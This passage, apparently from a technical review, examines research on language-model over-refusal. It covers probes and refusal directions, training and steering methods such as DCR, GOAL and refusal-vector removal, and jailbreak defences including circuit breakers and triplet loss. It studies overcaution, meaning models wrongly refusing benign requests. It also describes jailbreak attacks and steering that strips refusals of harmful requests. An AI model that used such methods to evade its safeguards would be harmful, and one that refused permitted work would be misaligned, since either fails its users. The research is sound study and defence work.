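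Chen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.837 to 0.871 for the figure of 0.858, but a standard approximation for 200 prompts per class gives a wider interval, roughly 0.82 to 0.90. With either interval, the drop to 0.737 by layer 17 is too large to be noise.

Wrong labels could also lower the score. OR-Bench's hard subset, from which the paper draws lookalikes for its other analyses, probably contains some truly harmful prompts. If a tenth of the lookalikes were harmful, even a perfect probe would score 0.95. But 28% of them would have to be harmful for a perfect probe to score 0.858, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

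Differences between collections can instead make the two kinds of prompt easier to separate. In those other analyses, the harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HEx-PHI and HH-RLHF, and the lookalikes from PHTest and OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues don't give separate sources for the 400 prompts behind the table, but if these come from the same collections, a probe could gain accuracy by recognising a collection's style.

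Llama-2-7B-Chat is also an unusually cautious model. Before further training, it answered only 26% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, while Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, answered 84%. Chen and colleagues measured only Llama 2's layers, so a newer model might have a different profile.

### When a probe has never seen a lookalike

Many safety probes are trained only on harmful and everyday prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seemingly harmful prompts in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*. They used 100 malicious prompts, 100 everyday prompts from Alpaca and 100 over-refused prompts from OR-Bench, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on the malicious and everyday prompts separated those two classes well but classified the over-refused prompts much like the malicious ones.

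Zhang and colleagues' experiment does not fully support their conclusion that the models cannot effectively distinguish the two kinds of request. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for how alarming the wording is and one for harm. Harmful requests sit at (3, 1), everyday requests at (0, 0) and lookalikes at (3, 0). A probe that scores requests along the line between the harmful and everyday averages computes three times the first number plus the second. Harmful requests score 10, everyday ones score 0, and the threshold is 5. Lookalikes score 9, so the probe classifies them as harmful, although the second number alone would separate them perfectly from harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' probe was trained on data that included lookalikes, so it could find such a difference.

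Zhang and colleagues also looked at which words each layer's activation would produce if the model stopped there. For everyday prompts, Llama-3-8B's most likely words included "sure" and "glad", and for malicious prompts "sorry" and "unfortunately". For over-refused prompts, they included both "sure" and "unfortunately". The paper's plots show over-refused and malicious prompts overlapping, but the two plotted dimensions account for only 47% of the variation at the last layer.

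A detector without a probe has a similar weakness. Nikolenko and colleagues score a prompt by how consistently the model's uncertainty about the next word moves in one direction through the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC was 0.941 with ordinary benign prompts for comparison, but fell to 0.348 with the benign half of JailbreakBench, a test suite whose benign prompts resemble its harmful ones.

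The paper attributes the fall to overlap between the classes, but complete overlap would give an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that benign prompts tend to score as more harmful than harmful ones. When the harmful prompts came from another suite, StrongREJECT, the AUROC was 0.090, so the detector separated the two collections very well but in the wrong order. This fits the paper's other conclusion, that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. Some labels are also doubtful. One prompt labelled "benign" asks for an email that gets a user to enter login credentials, as phishing emails do.

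Where lookalikes lie in the activations also depends on the task they involve. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks on alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. The requests it wrongly refused lay close to those it answered for the same task, not among the harmful requests it refused. On a scale where 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, grouping requests by task scored 0.45, while grouping them within a task by whether the model refused or answered scored only 0.17. A loss that pulls all lookalikes together as one class works against this structure, which is another reason to try finer classes.

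### Recognising harm and refusing are different things

Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that adding one vector, the refusal direction, to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions. They had computed this vector from harmful and harmless prompts, so researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by looking at requests that a model handles wrongly.

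They compared the last token of the user's text with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's markers. At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster was closer to the requests it handled wrongly. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the user's text, but closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the whole prompt. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster at the first position and to the harmless cluster at the second.

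Alternatively, the model might refuse these requests because it has misjudged them as harmful by the time it reaches the last marker. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the user's text. They then appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same vector makes the model refuse when it answers the request directly. If the refusal direction represented a judgement of harm, adding it should have changed this answer too.

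Later work supports the distinction in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, so they are almost perpendicular. The same paper compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

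This helps explain why separation peaks in the middle of the network. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was largest at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18 and stayed nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. The middle layers also held the least information about surface form. A probe for the prompt's language was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Late layers prepare the reply, and a cautious model often prepares the same reply for a harmful request and its lookalike. That would make their activations converge, as they do in Llama 2, although Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Chen and colleagues' layer-by-layer results also support Lu and colleagues' choice of a middle layer more directly than the evidence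 on uncertainty does.

A model's activations can therefore encode that a request is harmless even when the model refuses it. For such requests, the problem is how the model uses harmfulness to decide whether to refuse, so a loss that only makes harmfulness easier to read from the activations may not change the replies. Removing the refusal direction reduces over-refusal, but when Maskey and colleagues did this, refusals of harmful requests fell even more, from 68% to 20%.

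The choice of token also affects the baseline. Chen and colleagues took activations at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests cluster by whether the model refuses them. A probe at the end of the user's text might score above 0.858 without any change to the model, so a new loss should have to beat that probe too. It is unclear how much better this probe would do, because Zhao and colleagues' clusters show which group the mistakes tend to be closer to, not how often a probe would classify a seemingly harmful request correctly.

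### How much of the separation is vocabulary?

A probe can score well by detecting alarming words. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of everyday prompts contain a word from a list of alarming words. A detector that checks only for those words has an AUROC of 0.90. If 90% of the benign prompts also contain such words, the AUROC falls to 0.50.

Very early layers offer a rough check on whether a probe is detecting harm or just wording, because the model has done little processing there beyond taking in the words. Maskey and colleagues' probe separated over-refused from harmful requests almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. They warn that the two groups differ in wording and come from different datasets, so the result may be only weak evidence about harm. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found that even with matched prompts, a simple classifier could identify which of three forms a prompt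 had in at least 323 of 324 cases at every layer. Chen and colleagues' AUROC at layer 1 was only 0.612, which is more reassuring. But later layers can gather information about vocabulary from the whole prompt, so the rise to 0.858 need not come from harm alone. A classifier that only counts words, run on the same prompts, would be a better control.

Better still is a test set in which vocabulary gives nothing away. XSTest's pairs come close, but a probe could still learn that "person" is a worse sign than "Python process". Groups of four remove that clue:

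| | a business contact | anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| **How do I kill…** | harmful | benign |
| **How do I cultivate…** | benign | harmful |

Each verb and each object appears once in a harmful request and once in a benign one. Any score that adds up points for single words gives the two harmful requests the same total as the two benign ones, and its AUROC on the four is 0.5. A probe that does better must be using how the words combine. With many such groups, researchers could repeat the measurement at every layer and at both token positions, without splitting any group between the training and test data.

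Literature searches found one test that varies harm and alarming words independently. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average harm-probe score was 0.98 for harmful prompts without alarming words and 0.23 for benign prompts with them, although the model refused 59% of those benign prompts. In this small model, the probe therefore responded mostly to harm, while alarming words caused many of the wrong refusals. But removing a fixed list of words leaves other differences in wording, and the searches found no layer-by-layer measurement on fully matched prompts, so it is still unknown how much of the 0.858 comes from vocabulary.

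## Can a margin loss reduce over-refusal without weakening refusals of harmful requests?

In the most direct test of this question, Lu and colleagues trained three open models with Circle loss for less than a minute, then gave them ordinary safety fine-tuning. On the four over-refusal datasets held out from training, these models answered 3 to 37 percentage points more of the benign requests than models that had only the fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that got a safe response changed by −2 to +9 points. Chen and colleagues later trained four other models with the same method and found smaller gains or none, and slightly lower safety in every comparison.

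### How one refusal spreads to other requests

Suppose a model scales a request's activation to length 1 and computes a refusal score by taking its dot product with a weight vector. Training the model to refuse a harmful request adds a multiple of that request's scaled activation to the weights. If this raises the harmful request's score by 1, it raises a harmless lookalike's score by the cosine similarity between the two activations. At a similarity of 0.70, the lookalike's score rises by 0.70. If earlier training had reduced the similarity to 0.25, the score would rise by only 0.25.

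A real model has billions of weights in many layers, so the similarity that matters is between gradients. A prompt's gradient lists how much each weight affects the model's output for that prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt in training, $y$ its target reply and $x'$ some other prompt. Lu and colleagues use the approximation

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y), \qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top.$$

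Here $\pi$ is the probability of a reply's first token, which the model computes from the scores $z$. The model's weights are $\theta$, and the step size is $\eta$. $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability, and $K$ is the overlap between the two prompts' gradients. The formula covers only the first token because a reply that starts with "Sorry" is usually a refusal.

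They estimated the size of $K$ for 25 harmful and 25 seemingly harmful prompts from XSTest and 25 everyday prompts from Alpaca. The overlap between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was high and hardly changed during safety fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not separate the two kinds of prompt, and learning to refuse a harmful prompt can keep making the model more likely to refuse seemingly harmful ones. However, the size of $K$ doesn't show the direction of the effect, so a large $K$ could also mean that learning to refuse one prompt makes the model less likely to refuse the other.

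Chen and colleagues checked the direction of the effect in three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured how a training step on 200 harmful prompts changed the log-probability of a refusal, relative to the correct answer, for 200 lookalikes. Their gradient calculation predicted a shift towards refusal for at least 70% of the lookalikes in each model, at every stage of training. But the rank correlation between predicted and actual shifts was only 0.24 to 0.37. Shared gradients probably contribute to over-refusal, but they explain little about which lookalikes a model refuses.

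### Separating first, then teaching refusals

Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR) starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had safety training. Lu and colleagues, who developed the method, used Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B.

The first stage uses XSTest's 250 benign prompts and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Prompts in the same group are positives for each other, and a sampler balances the groups so that every batch also contains negatives. Training applies circle loss to the activations at the chosen middle layer (13 or 15) and changes only the layers up to that point. Three passes through the 750 prompts in batches of 32 take about 70 updates, none of which teaches the model to refuse.

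The second stage is ordinary safety fine-tuning on everyday instructions paired with answers and harmful prompts paired with refusals. It takes 18 to 24 minutes, and none of its 1,000 harmful prompts appear in the first stage. If the first stage has worked, the refusals should generalize to other harmful requests but not to requests that only seem harmful.

### The four alternatives

The simplest baseline uses only the second stage. Another adds XSTest's benign prompts, with answers, to the fine-tuning data. The remaining two steer a finished model by changing its activations while it runs.

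*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) derives refusal vectors from a set of example prompts and records how activations change from layer to layer for the harmful ones. It then compares each new request's activations with that record and, depending on the similarity, steers the layers most relevant to safety towards or away from refusal.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, instead remove one fixed vector for all requests. They averaged the activations for 128 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset that the model tended to refuse, and subtracted the average for 128 everyday prompts. Removing the resulting vector $w$ from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat raised compliance on the OR-Bench prompts from 14.8% to 100%. But it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, because $w$ overlaps with the vector $r$ for refusing harmful requests. They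 therefore subtract the overlap first:

$$w' = w-\lambda\,r\,(r\cdot w), \qquad x \leftarrow x-\hat w'(\hat w'\cdot x).$$

Here $r$ has length 1, $x$ is an activation, and $\hat w'$ is $w'$ scaled to length 1. With $\lambda=1$, compliance on OR-Bench rose to 65.6% while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 3.1%. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the model more permissive. For example, the model refused at $\lambda=1$ when asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, but gave instructions at $\lambda=0.6$.

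Lu and colleagues expected both steering methods to be unreliable, because the methods need activations that already separate harmful requests from seemingly harmful ones. As evidence, they ran k-means, an algorithm that groups points without using labels, on the activations for XSTest's prompts. The groups matched the true labels for less than 76% of prompts at every layer.

This is weak evidence about steering, which uses labelled examples. K-means finds the most prominent grouping, which may well be topic, even when a linear probe could separate the two kinds of request perfectly.

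### Results on three models

The table gives compliance rates on the five over-refusal collections. DCR and the baseline with added lookalikes were trained on XSTest's benign prompts, so high XSTest scores for these two show only that they learned those prompts. "Safety" is the share of 938 harmful prompts for which Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled the response safe. "Knowledge" is the average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. "Quality" is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini rated the model's answer better than the fine-tuning-only model's, so 50 means the two are equally good.

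| Model and method | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | XSTest | Safety | Knowledge | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | | | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 50.0 |
| With lookalikes added | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 50.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 40.2 |
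| *SCANS* | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 47.0 |
| DCR | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 51.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 50.0 |
| With lookalikes added | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 49.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 35.7 |
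| *SCANS* | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 45.5 |
| DCR | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 45.8 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 50.0 |
| With lookalikes added | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 49.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 46.2 |
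| *SCANS* | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 45.5 |
| DCR | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 46.0 |

DCR raised compliance for every model on every collection compared with fine-tuning alone. The largest gains were on OR-Bench, where compliance rose from 0.34 to 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.59 to 0.85 in Llama-3-8B. Safety fell from 0.93 to 0.91 in Llama, a difference of about 19 prompts that could be chance. In the smallest model, safety rose from 0.72 to 0.81, which is too large a change to dismiss as chance.

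DCR's advantage over steering is narrower. On the four collections other than XSTest, DCR averages 0.88 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, about the same as *SCANS*, and ties with Wang and colleagues' method in Qwen2.5-7B. In these cases, DCR stands out on safety and answer quality instead. *SCANS* left the smallest model giving safe responses to only 65% of harmful prompts, and Wang and colleagues' vector removal left Qwen2.5-7B with answers that GPT-4o-mini preferred only 35.7% of the time.

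Lu and colleagues may not have tested vector removal at its best. They removed the vector for refusing seemingly harmful requests but also added one for refusing harmful requests, whereas Wang and colleagues' main results come from removal alone. The added vector could explain why, in two of the three models, compliance on OR-Bench fell below that of fine-tuning.

DCR also has drawbacks. For the two larger models, GPT-4o-mini rated the answers given without DCR as better about 54% of the time. Llama's average on the knowledge tests fell by almost four points, and its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell from 0.45 to 0.39. Lu and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minimal, which fits the 1.5-billion-parameter model better than Llama. Qwen2.5-7B's knowledge average rose because its accuracy on two sets of science questions went up by six and eight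 points, a rise that Lu and colleagues do not explain.

The gains do not seem to come from how refusals were counted. When Lu and colleagues rescored Qwen2.5-1.5B with GPT-5.1 as the judge, DCR's lead on OR-Bench over fine-tuning alone grew from 11 points to 15. When they replaced Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service, DCR's safety lead shrank from nine points to six.

### How much separation to train for

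With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lu and colleagues varied the number of passes through the contrastive training data:

| Passes | XSTest | CoCoNot | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 51.4 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 44.3 |

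One pass, about 24 updates, already produced much of the gain. Five passes raised compliance further but damaged the answers.

The OR-Bench score for three passes is probably a misprint. The main results and the comparison of judges both give 0.83 for the same setting, and every other number in the row matches. With 0.83, the OR-Bench column also rises steadily, from 0.80 to 0.85. Lu and colleagues write that three passes gave the highest compliance on all five collections, but five passes did better on four of them, and on all five if 0.83 is correct. Three passes is still a sensible choice because quality falls with five.

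They also varied the number of harmful prompts while keeping the 250 benign ones. Compliance on OR-Bench was 0.76 with 250 harmful prompts, 0.80 with 750 and 0.79 with 1,250, all below both figures for the usual 500. They suggest that with too many harmful prompts, pairs of harmful prompts dominate the loss. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a sampler that balances the two groups in each batch. Safety stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 in all these experiments, so neither choice affected this model's refusals of harmful requests much.

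### Does the theory explain the gains?

Circle loss changes activations, while the diagnosis is about gradients. Lu and colleagues connect the two with a proposition. If the layers after the trained one stay frozen, they state, then

$$\|K(x',x)\|_F \le c\,h_{x'}^\top Q\,h_x + \Delta.$$

The left side is the size of the gradient overlap, $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the two activations, $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is a small error. The matrix $Q$ weights the parts of the activation by their effect on the gradient. If the proposition were true, a low enough weighted similarity would guarantee a small overlap.

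The proof in the preprint does not establish this. It shows that the overlap is at most $c\,\|G_{x'}\|\,\|G_x\|$, where $G_x$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the earlier weights. Step 4 shows that the product of these two norms is at most a certain average, and that the weighted similarity is also at most that average. It concludes that the product is at most the weighted similarity, which does not follow, because two quantities below the same bound can be in either order. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors' lengths is never smaller than their inner product, so apart from the small error, the product is at least the weighted similarity.

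The proposition itself can also be false. One counterexample is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, equal to 1. For the inputs 1 and −1, the activations are 1 and −1, and so are the gradients. The overlap and the weighted similarity are then both −1. The proposition requires the size of the overlap, which is 1, to be at most the weighted similarity, which is −1.

The assumptions support a weaker bound, $c\sqrt{(h_{x'}^\top Qh_{x'})(h_x^\top Qh_x)}$, plus an error term. But this bound depends on the lengths of the two activations, not the angle between them, and Circle loss uses only the angle.

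A second gap is that circle loss can lower the plain similarity $h_{x'}^\top h_x$ while raising the weighted similarity, even with an ordinary $Q$. Lu and colleagues argue that the weighted similarity must fall too, unless $Q$ is highly unusual. But if $Q$ simply counts the second number in each activation four times as much as the first, the activations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have plain and weighted similarities of 0.8. If training moves them to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), the plain similarity falls to 0.28 while the weighted similarity rises to 2.2.

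The version published at ICLR 2026 may have a different proof. Its abstract still describes the improvement as demonstrated "both theoretically and empirically".

After the contrastive stage, the gradient overlap between harmful and seemingly harmful prompts was much smaller, while the overlap between other pairs of groups changed little. This result was measured directly and doesn't depend on the proof. However, the 25 seemingly harmful prompts used in the measurement came from the 250 that the model had just trained on, so it doesn't show whether the overlap also falls for new prompts.

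To save computation, Lu and colleagues also calculated gradients for only part of the model, giving the last few layers as an example. The proposition leaves those layers out by assuming they are frozen. That assumption holds in the contrastive stage, but the spillover happens during the later fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues do not mention keeping the later layers frozen during that fine-tuning.

The later layers may provide a better explanation. The gradient of a weight matrix contains the activation it multiplies as a factor, so the overlap between two prompts' gradients contains the plain similarity of their activations as a factor. Refusal spread this way in the simple model with one vector of weights. Separating activations at layer 13 could therefore reduce spillover through the weights just above it, and this explanation doesn't require the proposition.

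### Changing the gradients directly

Chen and colleagues act on the same diagnosis during fine-tuning. They compute a gradient for each of 200 harmful prompts paired with a refusal, and find the ten directions that best summarise these gradients. When they train the model to answer a lookalike, they remove the part of the update that lies along those directions. For example, if refusals change the weights mainly along the first axis, and learning an answer would change them by (0.6, 0.8), they apply (0, 0.8) instead.

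For 70 to 76% of the seemingly harmful requests checked, the removed part of the update would have raised the log-probability of a refusal more than the log-probability of the correct answer. Removing ten random directions instead made over-refusal worse.

Their full method, GOAL, combines this projection with a Circle-style loss at the last layer. They trained with it on 500 prompts with replies, including 100 lookalikes, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table gives average compliance, in percent, over the five over-refusal collections.

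| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DCR | Contrastive loss only | Projection only | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 76.0 | 77.4 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 85.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 84.0 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8 | 93.1 | not tested | not tested | 95.3 |

The contrastive loss alone added 1 to 5 points, and projection alone added 2 to 7. Neither lowered the share of safe responses by more than about a point. Chen and colleagues tried a cruder remedy, halving the weight of harmful prompts in Llama-2-7B's training. Compliance on OKTest rose from 92% to 97%, but the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench fell much further, from 96% to 86%.

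DCR did worse here than in its original test. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on over-refusal in 12 of 20 comparisons, and its safety was lower in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 7 points on JailbreakBench. That suite has only 100 harmful prompts, so a single two-point difference means little, but chance is a less likely explanation for lower safety in all eight.

However, the experiment is not a close replication. The ordinary fine-tuning included lookalikes with answers, while DCR uses lookalikes only in its contrastive stage. Chen and colleagues were also promoting a competing method and kept DCR's original settings without tuning them for the new models. Overlap between the training and test prompts should have helped DCR, which trained on about 62 of XSTest's 250 benign prompts. The test used 225 of the 250, so at least 37 were in both.

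The starting model may matter most. Lu and colleagues began with base models, while Chen and colleagues used chat models that already refused harmful requests and some lookalikes. In a chat model, much of the spillover that DCR is supposed to prevent has already happened. Qwen3-8B also answered 93% of the benign prompts before this training, so it had little room to improve. Testing both methods on the same base models, with the same lookalikes, would show whether DCR's larger gains depend on separating the requests before a model learns its first refusals.

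## Can triplet training stop a model from answering harmful requests?

Triplet training can stop Llama-3-8B from giving useful answers to most harmful requests, even under strong attack. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) built the method on two earlier defences, circuit breakers and RepBend, in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They did not test whether the model still answers requests that only seem harmful.

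All three defences start from a finished chat model. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They often work by getting the model to begin a harmful answer, which it then tends to complete. The defences change the model's activations for harmful text so that the model can't complete the answer. Their labels therefore apply to a request together with its answer. Simko and colleagues count a pair as harmful if its content breaks the developer's rules and the answer is correct and informative.

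### Circuit breakers and RepBend

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train one copy of the model and keep another frozen. Both copies read the same text. Let $u$ be an activation in the frozen copy and $v$ the matching activation in the trained copy, with the subscript $h$ for harmful text and $b$ for benign text. The loss is

$$L = c_h\max\big(0,\cos(u_h,v_h)\big) + c_b\,\|u_b-v_b\|.$$

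The loss has two terms. The first reaches zero when the trained copy's activation for harmful text is perpendicular to the frozen copy's, and the second penalises any change to the activations for benign text. Training starts with almost all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. The loss covers the words of the harmful request as well as the answer. It doesn't specify where the harmful activations should go, so a model that begins a harmful answer often continues with nonsense.

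Training took 20 minutes on one GPU. Over ten tests, nine of them attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. The share of 500 ordinary, non-toxic requests that Llama refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

A probe achieved much of the same reduction in harmful replies without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data to stop a reply as soon as its activations looked harmful, and set the threshold so that the probes refused about as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did. Over five tests on Llama, the average attack success rate was 32.6% with no defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because the attacks did not target them.

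RepBend, from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, uses four terms:

$$L = \tfrac12\|v_b-u_b\| - \alpha\|v_h-u_h\| - \beta\,C + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The first term keeps benign activations close to their original positions, and the second pushes harmful ones away from theirs. $C$ is the average cosine similarity among activations for harmful requests. Some of these requests are followed by harmful answers and others by refusals, so raising $C$ moves the activations for harmful answers towards those for refusals. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained copy's word probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's on benign text.

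RepBend lowered the average success rate of eight attacks on Llama-3-8B from 34.0% to 3.1%. But the loss term that pushes harmful activations away has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss by pushing them farther. Simko and colleagues point out that someone therefore has to stop training at the right moment. Yousefpour and colleagues report that results can be sensitive to the weights of the loss terms.

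### Four properties and two triplets

Simko and colleagues list four properties that the new activations should have, and compare the three losses on them:

| Property | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign activations stay near their old positions | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful activations leave their old positions | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful activations lie close to one another | no | yes | yes |
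| Benign and harmful activations lie far apart | no | no | yes |

The first property preserves normal behaviour. The second matters because later layers may still turn an activation at the old position into a harmful answer. If the third holds, the model has less information to answer any particular harmful request in detail, and should give much the same reply to all of them. The fourth is the usual aim of metric learning.

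Two triplets cover all four properties. Let $\bar v_h$ be the average of the trained copy's harmful activations in the current batch, $d$ a distance, and $m_b$ and $m_h$ the margins:

$$L_b=\max\big(0,\;d(v_b,u_b)-d(v_b,\bar v_h)+m_b\big),$$
$$L_h=\max\big(0,\;d(v_h,\bar v_h)-d(v_h,u_h)+m_h\big).$$

In the benign triplet, the anchor is a benign activation in the trained copy, the positive is that activation's position before training, and the negative is the average of the harmful activations. In the harmful triplet, the anchor is a harmful activation, the positive is the harmful average, and the negative is the anchor's position before training.

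Suppose each activation has two numbers, $d$ is Euclidean distance, both margins are 15, and the average harmful activation is (12, 6). A benign activation has moved from (0, 0) to (0, 1). It is 1 from its old position and 13 from the average, so its loss is $1-13+15=3$. A harmful activation has moved from (9, −2) to (12, 2). It is 4 from the average and 5 from its old position, so its loss is $4-5+15=14$. Training can lower this loss by moving the harmful activation closer to the average or farther from its old position.

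Circuit breakers are a special case of this loss. If we drop the distances to the harmful average, use cosine distance in the harmful triplet and set its margin to 1, the harmful triplet becomes $\max(0,\,1-(1-\cos(u_h,v_h)))$, which is the first term of the circuit-breaker loss. The benign triplet becomes the second term if its margin is zero.

The argument for RepBend is looser. Simko and colleagues leave out the KL term, choose a margin so large that the harmful triplet never reaches zero, and replace the similarity between pairs of harmful activations with their distance to the average. If $D$ is the average cosine distance of $n$ vectors of length 1 to their mean, their average pairwise similarity is

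$$C=\frac{n(1-D)^2-1}{n-1}.$$

A smaller $D$ always means a larger $C$, so both versions pull the harmful activations together. But the relation is not linear, although the published proof assumes it is, so the two losses balance this pull differently against their other terms. RepBend also includes refusals among the activations it pulls together, while the triplet method averages only harmful pairs. RepBend is therefore closely related to the triplet loss but not an exact special case of it.

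### One training step

Simko and colleagues used 10,000 harmful pairs and 10,000 benign ones. At each step, both copies of the model process a batch of each kind, and the program collects activations from layers 20 to 31. It averages the trained copy's harmful activations, computes the two triplet losses and adds a KL term on the benign text. It then updates small matrices added to the trained copy rather than the full weights. The program recomputes the average for each batch, so the target moves as the model changes.

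The distance combines Euclidean and cosine distance, with margins of 500 for benign text and 1,500 for harmful text. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so only the Euclidean part can be large enough to meet these margins. If the activations never move that far, the harmful triplet loss keeps changing them throughout training, much as RepBend does. The margin sets a floor on the loss, but training with these settings may rarely reach it.

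A second version adds adversarial hard negatives. A safety-trained model refuses most plain harmful requests, so its activations for them may differ from its activations when it complies. To get more informative examples, Simko and colleagues train a small component to alter the model's activations until harmful answers become likely. About 30% of the harmful activations in training come from this component, which they update as the defence improves.

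These hard negatives are harmful examples that resemble benign ones. Training on them should reduce missed attacks, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid false alarms on benign requests that seem harmful.

### Results on Llama, and why the judges disagree

Simko and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B on up to 80 harmful tasks with GCG and the stronger REINFORCE-GCG, which both search for text to add to a prompt. They also tested 41 tasks with embedding attacks, in which an attacker with access to the model changes the input vectors directly instead of choosing words. For each of these 41 tasks, they tried six settings and counted the most harmful result. The table gives attack success rates in percent, according to the HarmBench judge (HB) and the StrongREJECT judge (SR).

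| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG, HB | REINFORCE-GCG, SR | GCG, HB | GCG, SR | Embedding, HB | Embedding, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 40.0 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
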